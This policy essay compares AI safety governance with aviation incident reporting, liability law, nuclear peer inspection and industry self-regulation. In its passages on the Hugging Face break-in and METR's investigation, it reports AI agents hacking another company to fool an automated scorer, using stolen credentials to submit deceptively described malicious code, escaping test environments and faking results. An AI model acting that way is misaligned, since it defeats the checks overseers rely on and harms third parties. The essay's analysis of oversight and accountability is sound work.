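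If any difference between the two countries halved every year, to use a made-up rate, a 30-day delay today would reduce the leader's lead by about a week two years later. If differences doubled every year, the same delay would reduce it by 120 days. Sytsma finds that both patterns are possible, and nobody can yet say which one applies to the United States and China. The model assumes that AI works reliably and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it, so it can help estimate how much of the lead a review would use up, but not the harm the review might prevent.

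## Investigation, incident reporting and liability after accidents

No review before release catches every fault, so safety also depends on what companies learn from each other's accidents. Competition makes this harder, because a company that admits a near miss gives its rivals something to use against it. American airlines found a way around this problem only after a crash that one of them could have warned the others about.

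On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, all 92 people on board died. The crew's chart showed the altitude limits poorly, and the air traffic control terms were confusing. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing in the same place. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) explains that United had just started an anonymous reporting programme. The crew reported the confusing chart, and United's other pilots and the FAA heard about it, but nobody had a reliable way to warn other airlines.

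### Reports without punishment

Five months after the crash, the FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme for the whole industry. It asked NASA to run the scheme, because pilots have little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved and shares the lessons. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

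The immunity is limited. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lists the conditions under which a pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot was unfit to fly. The pilot must also have a clean record for the past five years and file the report within ten days. By 1996 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts, and it said it had never breached confidentiality.

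The NTSB investigates accidents. The FAA had declined to enforce its advice about the DC-10's cargo door. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, the agency was originally part of the Transportation Department, which also contains the FAA. Congress moved it out in 1974 because an investigation may find fault with the regulator. The U.S. Code bars lawyers from using any part of the Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages, though they can gather their own evidence. The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the recommendations it has closed, which is about two-thirds of all those it has issued.

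### An 80% target

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that goal. Each member sent senior officials who could commit their organization to act, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007).

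CAST began with crashes like TWA's, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts reconstructed ten such accidents step by step and listed 106 changes that might have prevented them. A second team assessed how effective and practical each change would be, and CAST dropped those that cost a lot and achieved little. CAST then repeated the process for other kinds of accident. By October 2007 it had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

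CAST's analysts estimated the resulting fall in risk at 73%, just short of the target. To get this figure, they gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how much each project would have lowered its risk. Suppose there were two past accidents, with scores of 1 and 0.5. A project that would have cut the risk of the first by 60% and done nothing about the second would remove 40% of the total risk (0.6 divided by 1.5).

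The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", without saying how much each contributed. These contributions are hard to separate. Cockpit alarms that warn of nearby terrain, for example, were new equipment, a CAST project and eventually a legal requirement. CAST also began after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely anyway. Other countries make a poor comparison group because many adopted the same measures. CAST probably deserves a good part of the credit, but not for the whole 83% fall.

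A smaller success is easier to attribute to shared data. Pilots were starting to ignore terrain alarms, which sometimes went off when there was no danger. Analysts looked for the causes in data pooled from operators that do 99% of American commercial flying. CAST then proposed two changes, and pilots reported fewer false alarms.

### Why airlines share what they know

An airline can't hide a crash, and passengers frightened by one airline's crash may stop flying with any of them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) grew out of a crisis of confidence in the whole industry. Its work was also cheap, costing $540 million over 13 years and saving more than $670 million a year through fewer accidents, according to the Flight Safety Foundation article. An airline that warns others about a confusing chart also gives its competitors nothing they could sell.

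CAST is voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. The FAA can also stop an airline from flying.

These conditions are weaker in AI. The public learned of the July 2026 break-in because the victim, Hugging Face, announced it before OpenAI knew it was responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, OpenAI could have kept the matter private. An accident at one AI company may put people off AI in general, but it may also send them to a rival. And an honest account of what went wrong can give rivals useful information about how the company trains its models.

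### What AI companies must report

California, New York and the European Union all have reporting rules for frontier AI, though New York's do not take effect until January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the deadlines below come from a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen model files; catastrophes; some deception by models | Modelled on California's law | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or infrastructure; under the code, serious cyberattacks |
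| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Publication | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by a new state office | No duty to publish individual reports |

California's law did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been hurt. The law does cover models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European code covers serious cyberattacks, but about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the AI Act mostly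 excludes such models.

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore never have to report anything to California. A pilot's ten days, by contrast, start when the pilot knew, or should have known, about the mistake.

A $1 million fine is about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate, while the EU's maximum is about 11 days of any company's revenue. The main weakness of these rules, which a bigger fine would not fix, is that other developers may never see the reports. California exempts them from its public records law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have. United's near miss came six weeks before TWA's crash, so a yearly summary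 would probably have reached TWA too late.

California may tighten its law. In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

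### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing AI has had to an independent accident investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

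Investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In the popular account, the agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, but within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

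The investigation also found that agents looked for ways to cheat when their tasks were impossible, and the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Any company that uses the same test needs to know this, much as TWA needed to know about the Dulles chart.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. They could not look into earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They also could not ask why staff let the tests continue, which NTSB investigators would normally do. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that it noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI did invite the researchers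 back twice to fill gaps they had complained about.

The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. When one of those agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied.

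The researchers also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit this affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't need an invitation and can subpoena evidence, so it can be blunter. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped their test environments or faked results.

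### Voluntary reports and regular audits

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a two-part reporting system for AI, much like aviation's. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser harms. Gailmard and colleagues fear that a broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with poor reports or discourage people from taking part.

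A reporting duty that depends on how much harm an incident caused can miss an important warning, as California's did. It would be better to define some incidents by what the model did. If a model breaks out of a test environment and into another company's computers, that should count as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

Voluntary reporting would need something like the immunity aviation gives pilots who report incidents. California protects some employees who speak up, but a company that voluntarily reports a near miss gets no protection from lawsuits. Immunity could become an excuse for recklessness, so it would need aviation's exceptions for deliberate violations and for accidents.

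Audits could find problems before an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the best that AI companies get today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more private information and examine the whole organization. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

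Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the model changes, and want people to wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies. Payment is a harder problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, as drivers did with New York's emissions-testing garages. Brundage and colleagues recommend a government-backed body to audit the auditors.

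### When lawsuits change products

Lawsuits can punish a company even if it broke no reporting rule, and they sometimes make products safer. Ford recalled the Pinto four months after the jury verdict in the Grimshaw case, but NHTSA was also pressing the company at the time, so the recall can't be credited to the verdict alone.

In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists were paying high premiums for malpractice insurance, and their professional society began to study insurers' files on past claims. Many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody had noticed in time that they were not breathing properly. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and devices that track a patient's oxygen became routine. Lawsuits had made the injuries expensive, but doctors learned how to prevent them only because the society studied the claims together.

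In other cases payment came late or was small. Merck settled most Vioxx claims three years after it withdrew the drug, and Meta's settlement was about a month's revenue. California's AI law gives victims no new help because legislators dropped its liability provisions (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

### Proving that an AI company was at fault

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to show that the company was less careful than it should have been. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI company therefore can't defend itself by showing that its competitors skip the same precaution.

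The plaintiff usually also has to show that the company could have foreseen this kind of harm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a few months before the break-in, METR had reported that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. That makes it hard for OpenAI to claim it could not have foreseen its agents cheating, but it could still argue that it could not have foreseen them hacking another company. Since July, that argument has been hard for any developer to make.

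Publishing an accident report therefore helps future plaintiffs show that the company knew of the danger. The law keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits, but no similar rule covers METR's. A company worried about lawsuits might well not invite outside investigators next time.

The cause of the break-in was easy to establish because both sides had logs. It would be much harder to establish if a criminal used an open-weight model that someone else had retrained, because a court would have to divide the blame among the criminal, the person who retrained the model and its original developer. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to have similar responsibility. Even a user who was harmed directly may not be able to reproduce the answer that harmed them, because a model can respond differently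 each time.

The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but its revised product liability directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, will help plaintiffs prove their claims. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm.

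### Harm larger than the company

Damages can't deter a company from risking more than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. A safeguard that halves that chance is worth $50 billion to society (0.5% of $10 trillion) but only $5 billion to the company, which can't lose more than $1 trillion. If the safeguard costs $20 billion, the company will skip it, and raising the damages to $100 trillion wouldn't change that decision.

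The problem is worse for a struggling company. The same safeguard would be worth $250 million to a company valued at only $50 billion. A company that is falling behind its competitors may therefore have the least reason to be careful, even if the law treats every company alike.

Insurance helps only up to the amount that insurers can pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can collect quickly up to that amount, but, as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. They suggest that caps could still encourage AI companies to adopt strict, certified safety practices. That would be a reasonable bargain if the certification were rigorous, but otherwise a cap below a company's worth would give it even less reason to be careful.

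The law professor Gabriel Weil has also proposed charging companies extra for small accidents that could have been catastrophic. In the example above, the company could not pay $9 trillion of the $10 trillion. If one in every 1,000 such accidents became a catastrophe, a court would add $9 billion to the damages for each small one. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But a judge would need evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, and there is very little for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

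## Agreements among rivals on safety: nuclear operators, chemical makers, carmakers and AI companies

The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that could never pay for the catastrophe it might cause, but its competitors may have a reason to restrain it if its accident would ruin the whole industry. American nuclear operators acted on that reasoning after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Chemical makers tried something similar ten years later, with much weaker results. The government accused carmakers of cooperating to delay pollution controls.

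### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites in 2010, and that INPO inspected each site every two years.

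An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take up to two more weeks to write and review their report. They also watch the plant's operators do simulator exercises.

INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. At its annual conference, its president takes the chief executives into a private room and tells them every site's grade. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or a 4. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 means a shutdown, and INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of all the attendees, INPO congratulates only the sites that got a 1.

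This keeps top managers unusually well informed. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of American Electric Power says he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

Low grades are expensive as well as embarrassing, because the operators insure their plants through a company they own together, which considers the grades and charges well-run sites less. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance, and none has left. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it reports serious problems to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant.

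INPO needed that help at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep at work. The company's response did not satisfy them, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO criticised it so harshly that several executives lost their jobs in 1988. They left at least three years after the first reports, so peer pressure alone had worked slowly, if at all.

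INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives the results. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and it shut down automatically in an emergency six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

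It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined and there is no comparison group. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the utilities' own culture and a strong regulator for more recent gains. Two decades of INPO inspections did not prevent serious corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant. INPO reported on the corrosion in 2002 and blamed it partly on a weak safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO depends on money from the companies it inspects.

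Operators also had a commercial reason to take INPO's advice. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. Avoiding one such shutdown every ten years would roughly cover a reactor's share.

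### Chemical makers that graded themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to follow.

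Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for cutting pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member company for falling short.

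King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories have to file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A firm's score was how far its plants' emissions were from that estimate, in standard deviations.

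Members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members' scores. In a second comparison, of total emissions before and after the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. For individual plants, the increases were 13 points for non-members and 6 for members.

A likely reason is that firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their size and products would predict. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell careful companies from careless ones.

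When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. So the study is decent evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' cuts in toxic emissions, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, which would have looked like the programme's success without a comparison with non-members.

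The association was moving towards outside checks when King and Lenox wrote. King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme improve.

### Carmakers and the delayed device

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued America's four largest carmakers and their trade association. According to Time, the suit accused them of cooperating to hold back pollution-control technology. The companies had shared their patents on these controls since 1955, and the government had encouraged them to work together.

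The best example was a device that fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to every car from the 1963 models onwards, but the Justice Department said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed among themselves to wait. They had also allegedly said that fitting new exhaust controls to all 1966 models was technologically impossible, until firms outside the industry developed some.

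The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage joint work on pollution. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without bringing an indictment. The two sides settled in October 1969 with no admission of liability, and the Supreme Court upheld the settlement in March 1970, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (ELR, 1981) reports that the settlement stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators.

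States and cities had wanted a trial because a verdict would have helped their own claims for damages. But when private suits went ahead, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. Neither the settlement nor that concession establishes whether the agreement delayed the device's introduction at all.

### Telling a useful agreement from a harmful one

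A useful safety agreement sets a minimum and leaves every member free to exceed it, which is one way to tell it from a harmful one. INPO holds a dinner where it congratulates members that do better than they promised, whereas under the agreement the Justice Department described, a carmaker that installed the device early would have broken the deal.

Responsible Care also set minimum standards, so standards alone are not enough. Somebody has to check that members meet them, and a member that doesn't has to lose something it values.

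It also matters whether the body that writes safety standards lobbies for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote standards for offshore drilling safety while lobbying against regulation. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could already meet. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, partly because it thinks lobbying would damage its credibility.

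Agreements to slow AI down are awkward because a promise to hold back a powerful model until its safeguards are ready sets a minimum for safety but also limits how good a product customers can buy. The carmakers' alleged pact only limited product quality. An AI agreement would be easier to defend if the delay ended when a company met a safety condition that outsiders could check, rather than on a date chosen to suit the companies' sales plans.

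### What Anthropic promised, and what it took back

Anthropic first tried to lead by example. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised stricter safeguards if its models reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. If it could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release. Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments would eventually require something like it.

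Part of this worked. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that eleven other companies had one by early 2026. Anthropic also switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. It also replaced Anthropic's obligation to protect its models against theft by foreign governments with a recommendation for the whole industry. The old policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new one raises the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer commits Anthropic to making such a case.

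Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also admits that its thresholds proved much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. More powerful models are released before longer laboratory studies produce results.

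Version 3.0 also added commitments. Anthropic will keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do. Every three to six months, it will publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It will also publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress. If a competitor has a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, provided the cost is similar.

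Critics say the pause commitment made it embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and that a report admitting high risk won't cause the same alarm. Some feel misled because Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Other companies may now weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Williams and Freund share several of these worries, and add that if Anthropic really thinks the problem is collective, it should push harder for regulation.

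They still came to accept the new version after a negative first reaction. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise that nobody will keep. The old version also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

Their account of the policy's escape clause is more worrying than their conclusion. In 2023 Anthropic could relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the third, Anthropic will adopt the stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The clause about rivals has broadened with each revision, which by Barkett and colleagues'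 test suggests drift rather than learning. Anthropic did learn something about its tests, and it kept the protections it already had. But it names competition as a reason for giving up a safety commitment, which is more direct evidence that competition weakened safety than exists for Ford or McDonnell Douglas.

Its fear of falling behind may also have been exaggerated, at least for short pauses. Six months later OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and in September it shelved a finished model, but it was still among the leaders in December.

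### A limit on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress but that companies must also preserve humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

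Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text during its first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here is about 2.1. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

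Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although, as he says in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Rivals need such figures to check that everyone is keeping to a limit. (In some models of AI races, though, knowing that you are ahead makes you less careful.)

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. It ignores what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, and so misses much of what makes the model capable. It is easy to game, for instance by measuring models on harder text, which would worsen a company's score and make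 it seem further from the limit. And a cap on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, the stage at which GPT-4o learned to flatter its users.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a measure of the first drawback. It found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the best open-weight models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would stretch a year of progress to about 23 months (12 divided by 0.52), or between 16 and 34 months given the uncertainty in the estimate. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially once a cap made every other method of improvement more attractive. Even so, halving the speed of progress would give safety researchers a good deal more time.

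Separate promises by each company would have the same weakness as Responsible Care unless outsiders could verify them. Each company would otherwise run its own tests and report its own results.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they allege that the companies' leaders in effect agreed to restrict competition by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

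Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and the release schedules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that month would help the defence. But the suit shows why a company's lawyers might advise it to stay out of such talks. The government sued carmakers even though it had encouraged them to cooperate.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The carmakers' case supports their view. A broad exemption for "safety cooperation" could have covered an agreement to delay a $10 device, since the companies would have called it cooperation on pollution. Guidance could let AI companies share test methods, dangerous findings and accident reports, but not release dates or prices.

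Guidance on what companies may discuss would still not let them enforce an agreement. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often limit the penalties that members of an industry can impose on each other, which is partly why Responsible Care had no penalties. A legal limit would avoid this problem, because companies obeying it would not need to agree among themselves to slow down.

### Which of INPO's advantages AI companies have

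| What helped INPO | Nuclear operators | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 26 utilities in 2010 | Three leaders and a handful of others |
| A shared reputation | One accident could close every plant | An accident may send customers to a rival |
| A credible inspector | Experts with industry pay and wide access | Outside researchers, when a company invites them |
| A penalty for leaving | Probable loss of insurance | Bad publicity |
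| No rival outside | Every operator belonged | Chinese developers and open-weight models |

AI companies have some of the advantages that helped nuclear operators cooperate on safety. A big enough disaster would hurt them all, as the accident at Fukushima in Japan hurt nuclear power in America and Germany. On smaller risks, their interests diverge more than the utilities' did. Regulation limited competition between utilities when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, so an engineer who showed another company how to run a pump safely gave away little competitive advantage. The methods that make an AI model reliable often help it sell, so a company that shares them may help its rivals.

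The inspector would be the easiest to supply. INPO's 2010 budget equals about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Staffing would be harder than funding, because INPO borrows inspectors from other members, and no AI company would want a competitor's engineers reading its training methods. The oil spill commission reported the same worry about drilling technology. An AI inspectorate would probably need mostly permanent staff, who would have to wait a long time before joining a company they had inspected.

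Rivals would need help from outside the industry to penalize a company for leaving a safety agreement. The commission suggested that the government could let companies drill offshore only if they joined a safety institute. Governments could likewise buy AI only from developers that accept inspection, and insurers could refuse to cover the others. Such threats would matter less to a company that sells mainly to consumers.

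Even INPO has a growing problem with companies that stay outside it. Several start-ups developing new kinds of reactor have hesitated to join. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in an Energy Department programme to test such reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which it credits largely to INPO. If start-ups stay out of INPO while the NRC inspects less, the start-ups and the NRC will each be relying on the other to catch safety problems they miss.

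Some safety agreements depend more than others on every developer joining. If AI companies warned each other about faulty tests and new ways that agents escape, the warnings would help every member even if a Chinese developer never joined. But an agreement to limit capability loses much of its value as soon as a developer outside it builds a more capable model.
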